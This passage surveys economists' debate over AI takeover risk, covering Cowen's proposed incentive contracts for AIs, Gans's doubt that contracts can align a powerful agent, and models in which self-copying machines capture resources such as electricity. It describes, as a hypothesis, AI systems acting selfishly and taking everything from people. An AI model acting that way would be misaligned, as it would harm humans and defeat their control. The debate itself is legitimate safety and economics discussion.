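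Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) responded to Hendrycks, who had argued that competition would favour selfish AI. In it, Cowen asked for a model in which people choose the AIs that please them and use contracts to motivate them. He suggested that a well-designed contract might get the best possible result from a risk-neutral AI. For instance, a mine's owner could charge the AI a fixed fee of 60 and let it keep everything the mine earns. The AI would then have every reason to run the mine efficiently, because it would bear any losses.

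Gans had already explained why he doubted such contracts would be enough. He thought economists' tools for aligning an agent with its employer were imperfect and couldn't eliminate large-scale risks, so the only sure way to prevent harm from a powerful agent was to take away its ability to act. The mine contract, for example, works only if the AI can't keep the mine without paying the fee.

When Ely and Szentes released their paper in 2023, Cowen wrote that "we finally have a model of some of these claims". He suggested dropping its assumption of constant returns to scale, so that rising costs would make it harder for machines to keep copying themselves. But the fixed supply of electricity already makes costs rise in the model, and this limits the number of machines without leaving anything for people. He also wanted richer contracts. These would be hard to apply to machines that don't respond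 to pay, though firms could still reward the companies that supply good machines.

Two years later Cowen shared Thompson's paper, complaining that "AI doomer types still are dropping the ball" and that they had left the job to an economist. Thompson's model is formal, but it mostly identifies reasons why an AI would not take everything.

By September 2026 Cowen was asking for predictions that people could invest in. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, replied that people worried about AI safety had given him mostly bullish investment advice, such as to buy shares in the chip company Nvidia, and that it had paid off well. A direct bet on extinction can't pay out, because nobody would be left to collect. People can bet on scarcity by buying land, power stations or chip companies, but the prices of these assets could rise whether AI was about to make their owners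 rich or take everything from them.
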